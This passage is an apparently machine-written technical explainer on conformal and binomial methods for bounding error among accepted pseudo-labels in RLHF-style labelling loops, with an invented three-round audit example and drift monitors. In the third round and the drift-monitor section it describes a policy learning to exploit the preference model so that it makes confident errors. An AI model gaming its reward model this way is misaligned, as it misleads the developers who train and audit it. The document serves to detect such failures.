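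Their closest experiment to a moving-policy loop uses a language model with 14 million parameters to design artificial sequences. In each round, the model writes sequences, a test function scores them, and DPO trains the model on the results. Sequences that break a certain rule are infeasible. Without a limit on infeasible sequences, they soon made up more than 80% of the samples. The method kept this share under control, and with limits above 60% it also found slightly better sequences than training without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer tests. In a different task, where the method chose which examples to label for a prediction model, it kept rule violations at a 20% limit.

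### Adapting policy control to preference labels

In preference labelling, the context is a prompt, the action is a pair of answers, and the loss depends on the pseudo-label. Counting every accepted wrong label as 1 and everything else as 0 would limit errors as a share of all pairs, which isn't the same as the accepted-label error. A different loss fixes this:

| Result for a pair | Loss |
|---|---|
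| Accepted and right | 0 |
| Accepted and wrong | 1 |
| Rejected | $\alpha$ |

The average of this loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the expected number of errors is at most $\alpha$ times the expected number of acceptances. If the average loss exceeds $\alpha$, the error rate among accepted labels exceeds $\alpha$ by that excess divided by the acceptance rate. In the example with a limit of 0.118, a loop that accepts 40% of pairs could have an accepted-label error of up to 14.5%.

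The loss is bounded, and the developer can compute the policies' probabilities. The prompts stay comparable if every round draws them from the same source, but not if the policy writes its own prompts or the developer switches to harder ones. The preference model can change between rounds because the new model can relabel the old pairs, as long as it hasn't trained on them.

The starting policy is safe if the first-round threshold keeps the error rate among accepted labels below the limit, with some room to spare. If the threshold accepts 40% of pairs and 5% of those labels are wrong, the average loss is 0.08. With a 10% limit, only 0.02 remains for the allowance and any rise in error. A developer who uses the whole 10% in the first round has no margin left for changing the policy.

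The guarantee covers only labels on the capped policy's answers. The developer can still train and release the uncapped policy, but the answers in the next training set will reflect less of what that policy has learned.

### A high-probability version

Conformal Policy Control's guarantee holds only in expectation, and its practical weights have no proven relation to the exact ones. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses.

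Guo and colleagues approximate the exact weights with a table that has a row for each policy and a column for each example. Each cell contains the probability that the row's policy would choose the column's action. They repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, because each policy chose one example and each example came from one policy. The row for the new policy gives the weights. To choose a policy, they then:

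1. Estimate the risk of every candidate policy from the weighted losses.
2. Simulate how far these estimates could be off by multiplying each example's contribution by a random normal number and adding up the results.
3. Record the largest simulated error over all candidates, and repeat this many times.
4. Add the $1-\delta$ quantile of these largest errors to every estimate.
5. Choose among the candidates that are still within the limit, or return to the safe policy if there are none.

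The extra margin covers all candidates at once, so choosing among them doesn't invalidate the guarantee. However, the guarantee is only asymptotic. The chance of exceeding the limit falls to $\delta$ or below as the number of observations grows without bound, but the theorem doesn't bound that chance for any given number of human labels.

The proof also requires every policy to give every action at least some fixed probability. This is reasonable for a choice among a few options, but a particular 500-token answer usually has a probability close to zero.

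The method kept risk within the limit often enough in tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions. The safety question test is most like selective labelling, since a language model could decline to answer and the risk was the error among its answers. But that test used a fixed series of model versions that didn't learn from the collected data, so only the other two tests included feedback.

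### Adjusting the threshold after each checked label

The methods so far require some knowledge of how the data change. For large and unknown changes, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an approach with a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over a stream of data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced this approach. It makes a prediction set for each new example, observes the true label and adjusts the miss rate used for the next set:

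$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 10% target and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Similarly, it can't go far above 1. The sum of all the adjustments is therefore limited. If the method starts at its target ($\alpha_1=\alpha$) and the target is below 50%, the average miss rate $\bar e_T$ over $T$ labels satisfies

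$$|\bar e_T-\alpha|\le\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}\right).$$

For a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 1,000 human labels, the average miss rate could still be 18 percentage points off target, and guaranteeing that it is within one point requires 18,100 labels. A larger step size gives a tighter bound but makes the sets fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks. It stayed close to its target for all of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed. But it lost coverage in 2024 experiments by Prinster and colleagues, where a model chose its own training examples.

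For preference labels, the developer could adjust the acceptance threshold $\lambda$ directly each time a person checks an accepted label:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

Now $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the pseudo-label is wrong. The threshold can't rise much above 1, because at that point it accepts nothing and stops changing. By the same argument, the error among $R$ checked labels is at most

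$$\alpha+\frac{1+\gamma-\lambda_1}{\gamma R} .$$

With a starting threshold of 0.8 and a step size of 0.005, the bound is $\alpha+41/R$. With a 10% target, that is 14.1% after 1,000 checks. But the threshold can get stuck above 1, in which case the developer would have to restart it.

The bound covers only labels that people have checked, which no longer need pseudo-labels. If the checked labels are chosen at random, they are informative about the rest, but the developer must keep checking labels as long as the policy changes. The average error rate can also be much lower than the rate in a single round. If one round has 20% errors and the next has none, the average is 10%, but the policy has already trained on the first round's mistakes.

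### Which method suits which loop

| Method | Main assumptions | Human labels needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitted labelling | Fixed pool, random split, no information passed between the halves | One calibration set, divided between the halves | Same as in the first round |
| Reweighting | Known probabilities under both policies, unchanged human judgments, and no new answers that the old policy could never write | Old labels, with the number rising by a factor of about $e^{2\,\text{KL}}$ | In expectation or with high probability, given exact weights |
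| Conformal Policy Control | The same, plus a safe starting policy, stable prompts and a stable choice of cap | Labels on answers from the starting policy or later capped ones | In expectation, with a small overrun; asymptotic in the high-probability version |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None about how the data change | New labels throughout | Average over a long stream |

Cross-fitted labelling is the best choice for a fixed pool, since it restores the original guarantee without new human labels. If the policy changes between rounds, the developer can measure the shift before paying for new labels. At a shift of 0.1 nats per answer, reweighting keeps two-thirds of the old labels' value. At 1 nat or more, the developer needs to either limit how far the policy shifts or get human labels on its new answers.

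## Auditing a labelling loop: a worked example over three rounds

A developer who can buy fresh human labels in every round can audit each round separately, without carrying over a guarantee from the previous one. They freeze the policy and the preference model, have the preference model label the new pairs, and have people label a random sample of the same pairs. This audit measures the error on the current policy's answers, so the developer doesn't need to reweight old labels or assume anything about how the policy has changed.

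### Two ways to draw the sample

The developer can sample from all new pairs or only from those the model accepts. If the threshold accepts 40% of pairs, auditing 300 accepted pairs takes about 750 human labels when sampling from all pairs and 300 when sampling only from accepted ones. The larger sample also covers pairs below the threshold, so it can show that a looser threshold would be safe. A sample of accepted pairs contains no information about the rest, so the developer can only use it to confirm or tighten the threshold. The extra 450 human labels are useful for training after the audit because they fall on pairs where the model was unsure.

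Some developers will want to check more of the doubtful labels. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) describes an audit of machine-labelled records in which people checked a random sample of 293 and another 25 with low-confidence labels. The researchers estimated the error from the random sample alone, since including the other 25 would have made the estimate too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) instead samples at random within bands of confidence and weights each band by its share of the pool. This estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, but the simple binomial bound no longer applies.

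Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, have people check every label below the threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of those above it. Each error that people find moves the threshold. With $\gamma=0.05$ and a target of 10%, an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.1 steps, while an error above it raises it by 17 steps, because each error found there stands for about 20. The target is the share of the model's errors that nobody checks. For batches of at most $b$ labels and a step size of $\eta$, this share differs from the target by at most

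$$\frac{1/\eta+b/\gamma}{\text{expected number of errors}} .$$

The bound needs no assumption about the data, and it holds even if the model learns from the audits. However, for three batches of 20,000 pairs with 12,000 errors in total, it gives a limit above 33, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1. The method suits a long stream of small batches, and it requires people to label every pair below the threshold.

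### Splitting the failure probability

If each of three audits has a 0.1 chance of wrongly passing a threshold, the chance of at least one wrong pass can be as high as 0.3. To keep that chance at or below 0.1, the developer can give each round a failure probability of 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

This works even though the results of one round affect the next. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves it for systems that test proposed changes to themselves. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it, which fresh random labels ensure. The developer must fix each round's share before seeing its labels, and an audit that fails or is cut short still uses up its share. In one of the paper's simulations, a system adopted any change that looked better on eight test comparisons. In 76.5% of the 40-round runs, it adopted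 at least one change that brought no improvement.

A developer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can give round $t$ a share of $0.1/[t(t+1)]$. The first three shares are 0.05, 0.017 and 0.008, and the total never exceeds 0.1.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. Its default rule becomes more lenient after each success. Over three rounds, it would allow failure probabilities of 0.033, 0.067 and just under 0.1 if the first two rounds passed. In the paper's experiments with AI agents, 45.6% of updates were inferior when a higher validation score was enough for acceptance, compared with 2.8% of those accepted under the paper's method. The more lenient rule is reasonable when one bad round does little harm. In a moving-policy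 loop, a bad round affects every later policy, so the example below uses the equal split.

### The three rounds

In this invented example, each round has 20,000 new pairs and the target error is 10%. The developer lists the thresholds in advance and tests them from strict to loose with the binomial bound. For $n$ audited labels, the number of errors allowed is the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\,0.1)\le k\bigr)\le \tfrac{0.1}{3} .$$

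| Round | Threshold | Audited labels above it | Wrong labels | Wrong labels allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 4 | passes |
| 1 | 0.90 | 200 | 8 | 12 | passes |
| 1 | 0.80 | 300 | 18 | 20 | passes |
| 1 | 0.70 | 400 | 34 | 28 | fails |
| 2 | 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 4 | passes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 12 | passes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 20 | fails |
| 3 | 0.98 | 100 | 13 | 4 | fails |
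| 3 | 0.95 | 200 | 24 | 12 | not reached |
| 3 | 0.90 | 300 | 33 | 20 | not reached |

In round one, the developer has no threshold yet, so she samples 750 pairs from all the new ones. At a threshold of 0.80, 18 of the 300 accepted labels are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, 18 or fewer errors would occur with probability 0.0097. The upper bound on the error rate is 9.1%. The threshold accepts 40% of the pool, which gives 8,000 pseudo-labels.

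After training on these labels, the policy writes new answers, and the same threshold now accepts 48% of pairs. The developer audits 300 of the accepted labels and finds 27 errors. That is 9%, below the target, but a true error rate of 10% would produce 27 or fewer errors 32% of the time. The upper bound on the error rate is 12.6%, so the 0.80 threshold fails. At 0.90, the developer finds 11 errors in 200 labels, which gives a bound of 9.3%, so the developer adopts that threshold and keeps 6,400 pseudo-labels. With the decreasing shares, the developer could have accepted at most 10 errors in 200 in round two, so the threshold would have risen to 0.95.

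In round three, the strictest threshold fails with 13 errors in 100, which ends the search. The looser thresholds would have failed too. The error is highest among the most confident labels, as it would be if the policy had learned to write answers that the preference model overrates. The developer accepts no labels from this round and stops labelling. Auditing another 300 labels in the hope of a better result would be a fourth test, and no failure probability is left for it.

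A failed audit doesn't prove that the labels are bad. If the true error rate were 6%, an audit of 300 labels would still find more than 20 errors about a quarter of the time.

The three audits used 1,350 human labels, and the loop produced 14,400 pseudo-labels. Labelling those 14,400 pairs by hand would have taken almost eleven times as many human labels as the audits. This is a fairer comparison than labelling all 60,000 pairs by hand, which would also have covered the 45,600 pairs that got no accepted pseudo-label. The saving depends on the size of the pool. With 2,000 pairs per round, the loop would have produced 1,440 pseudo-labels for the same 1,350 human labels, and the developer might as well have used human labels throughout.

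### Stopping an audit early

The binomial bound requires a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks the result after every label and stops when it looks good will pass bad thresholds too often. Wu and colleagues describe a test that works like a series of bets and allows stopping at any time. For a 10% target, the developer could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.044 for each right label and by 0.6 for each wrong one, and pass the threshold if the stake reaches 30. If the true error is 10% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 30 is at most 1/30.

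This flexibility can require more labels. After 18 errors in 300 labels, the stake is only about 19, so the threshold that passed in round one would not yet pass. But if only 2% of labels were wrong, the stake would typically reach 30 after about 105 labels.

Choosing which labels to check can save much more. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 wildlife records, directing checks to the groups where they expected the most uncertainty. They needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows early stopping. An auditor should also record what kinds of errors occur, because some distort results more than others. In their data, wrong species labels had inflated a biodiversity score from 4.94 to 8.16, and mistaking cattle for lions raises such a score far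 more than confusing two common species.

### Warning signs between audits

Some signs of trouble need few or no new human labels, but none can replace an audit.

**The acceptance rate rises while the audited error doesn't fall.** In the example, acceptance at 0.80 rose from 40% to 48%, and the audited error rose from 6% to 9%. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence. Comparing it with the audited error is more informative but noisy, because with two audits of 300 labels, a three-point rise would happen by chance roughly one time in ten.

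**Confidence piles up near 1.** Training on hard pseudo-labels causes this even when the labels are good, but it does show that an old confidence threshold no longer has the same meaning. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses low confidence as a stand-in for error in image classifiers that keep training on unlabelled data. Suppose 8% of old labelled examples had low confidence but a right label, and 30% of new examples have low confidence. If that 8% share has not risen, at least 22% of the new labels are wrong.

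Schirmer and colleagues reset the low-confidence cut-off on old labelled data after each update, which corrects for a general rise in confidence but not for overconfidence that appears only on the new policy's answers. Their method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection, and a policy that exploits the preference model leads it to make errors with high confidence.

**Accepted labels drift towards longer answers.** The drift alone proves little, because the policy may be writing longer answers that people also prefer. Comparing the model's choices with people's on the same audited pairs gives much stronger evidence. If the model picks the longer answer in 65% of the pairs and people do so in 55%, they disagree on at least 10% of the pairs. The true rate may be higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

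### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal martingale turns the betting idea into a continuous test of whether new data still resemble the old. It works as follows:

1. Give each new example a score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the human label.
2. Compute a p-value, which is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are higher than the new one, with ties broken at random.
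3. Multiply the stake by a factor that depends on the p-value. A bet on low p-values can use $1.5-p$, which averages 1 if the p-values are uniform.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake has grown by a factor of $c$.

If the data are exchangeable, then the p-values are independent and uniform, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/c$. If the new scores are so high that every p-value is 0.1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4 with each example and passes 100 after 14.

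In a moving-policy loop, the answers change every round, so an ordinary martingale can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the old scores to allow for an expected change in the inputs, and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, the correct labels for given inputs have probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. On three datasets with changed labels, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled examples to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks errors directly.

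Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory by adding the condition that the next example may depend on which examples came before, but not on their order. A loop that trains a new policy each round can easily violate this condition, so it is safer to start a new martingale whenever the policy changes. The weights also become extreme when policies differ a lot, as with any reweighting of old labels.

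A martingale can fail to detect a large change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated two related quantities and moved their averages from (0, 0) to (20, 10). The p-values stayed uniform because the distribution of the scores did not change. A much smaller move, to (2, 2), multiplied the stake by more than $10^{255}$. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) states the general rule that no martingale built on the scores can detect a change that leaves their distribution the same.

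For preference labels, whether this matters depends on the score. A martingale on confidence alone needs no human labels, but it can't detect a policy that replaces confident right labels with equally confident wrong ones. The score in step 1 needs a human label for each pair, but if its distribution hasn't changed, the accepted-label error hasn't changed either. This is because, with a threshold $\lambda$ above 0.5, an accepted label is right when the score is at most $1-\lambda$ and wrong when it is at least $\lambda$.

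The model that produces the scores should stay fixed during the test. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, monitored forecasting models that kept updating on the same errors the monitor used. All 135 runs on clean data raised an alarm, partly because successive forecasts overlapped and their errors were not exchangeable. The updates could also hide a lasting change, because the updated model soon adapted to it, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. A developer can therefore score each round's audited pairs with a frozen copy of the first preference model as well as the current one.

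### Learning where the model fails

A martingale can show that something has changed, but not which labels to distrust. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train a second model to predict where the first one is wrong:

1. Collect human labels on a random sample of the new data and split them in two.
2. On one part, train an audit model to predict whether the old model's label is right. It can use the input, the old model's confidence and other signals.
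3. With two possible labels, give the old model's choice the audit model's probability $r$ and the other label $1-r$.
4. Use the other part to calibrate conformal prediction sets from these probabilities.

If the preference model picks answer A but the audit model gives this choice a 30% chance of being right, the corrected probabilities favour B. The method requires labels from the new data but no assumption about what changed.

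Zhou and colleagues tested it on tumour images, with 90% from a familiar hospital and 10% from another. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal sets covered well under 90% of the images where the old model was unreliable. The audit model raised coverage on those images without making the sets much larger on average.

The guarantee applies to coverage, so it doesn't limit the accepted-label error. A developer could instead use the audit model's probability as the confidence score and set the acceptance threshold on the second part with the ordered binomial test. The 300 labels from the failed third round could train the audit model, but they include only 33 errors. Setting the new threshold would require fresh labels and a new allowance for failure. Zhou and colleagues also name small samples as the method's main weakness, and they leave continually changing data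 to future work.

### What to report

An outsider can check a claimed error limit if the developer publishes:

- who the annotators were, how many judged each pair, how ties counted, and whether annotators saw the model's label first
- which versions of the policy and preference model were frozen, and how the random sample was drawn from which pairs
- the target, the sample size, the list of thresholds and the failure probability for each round, with evidence that all were fixed before the labels came in
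- the number of audited and wrong labels at every threshold tested, including rounds that failed or broke off
- the number of pseudo-labels accepted in each round, and whether any audit labels later went into training

The first item matters because people who see the model's label may simply agree with it. Auditors in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* worked from the machine's labels, so the paper treats the measured precision as an upper bound.

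If the report for round two states that 11 of 200 labels were wrong at a threshold of 0.90, with a failure probability of 0.033, anyone can recompute the limit of 9.3%. The 5.5% error rate alone would not be enough to check the claim. An outsider with access to the accepted pairs could also have 100 of them labelled independently. If the true error were at most 10%, this check would find 17 or more wrong labels no more than about 2% of the time.
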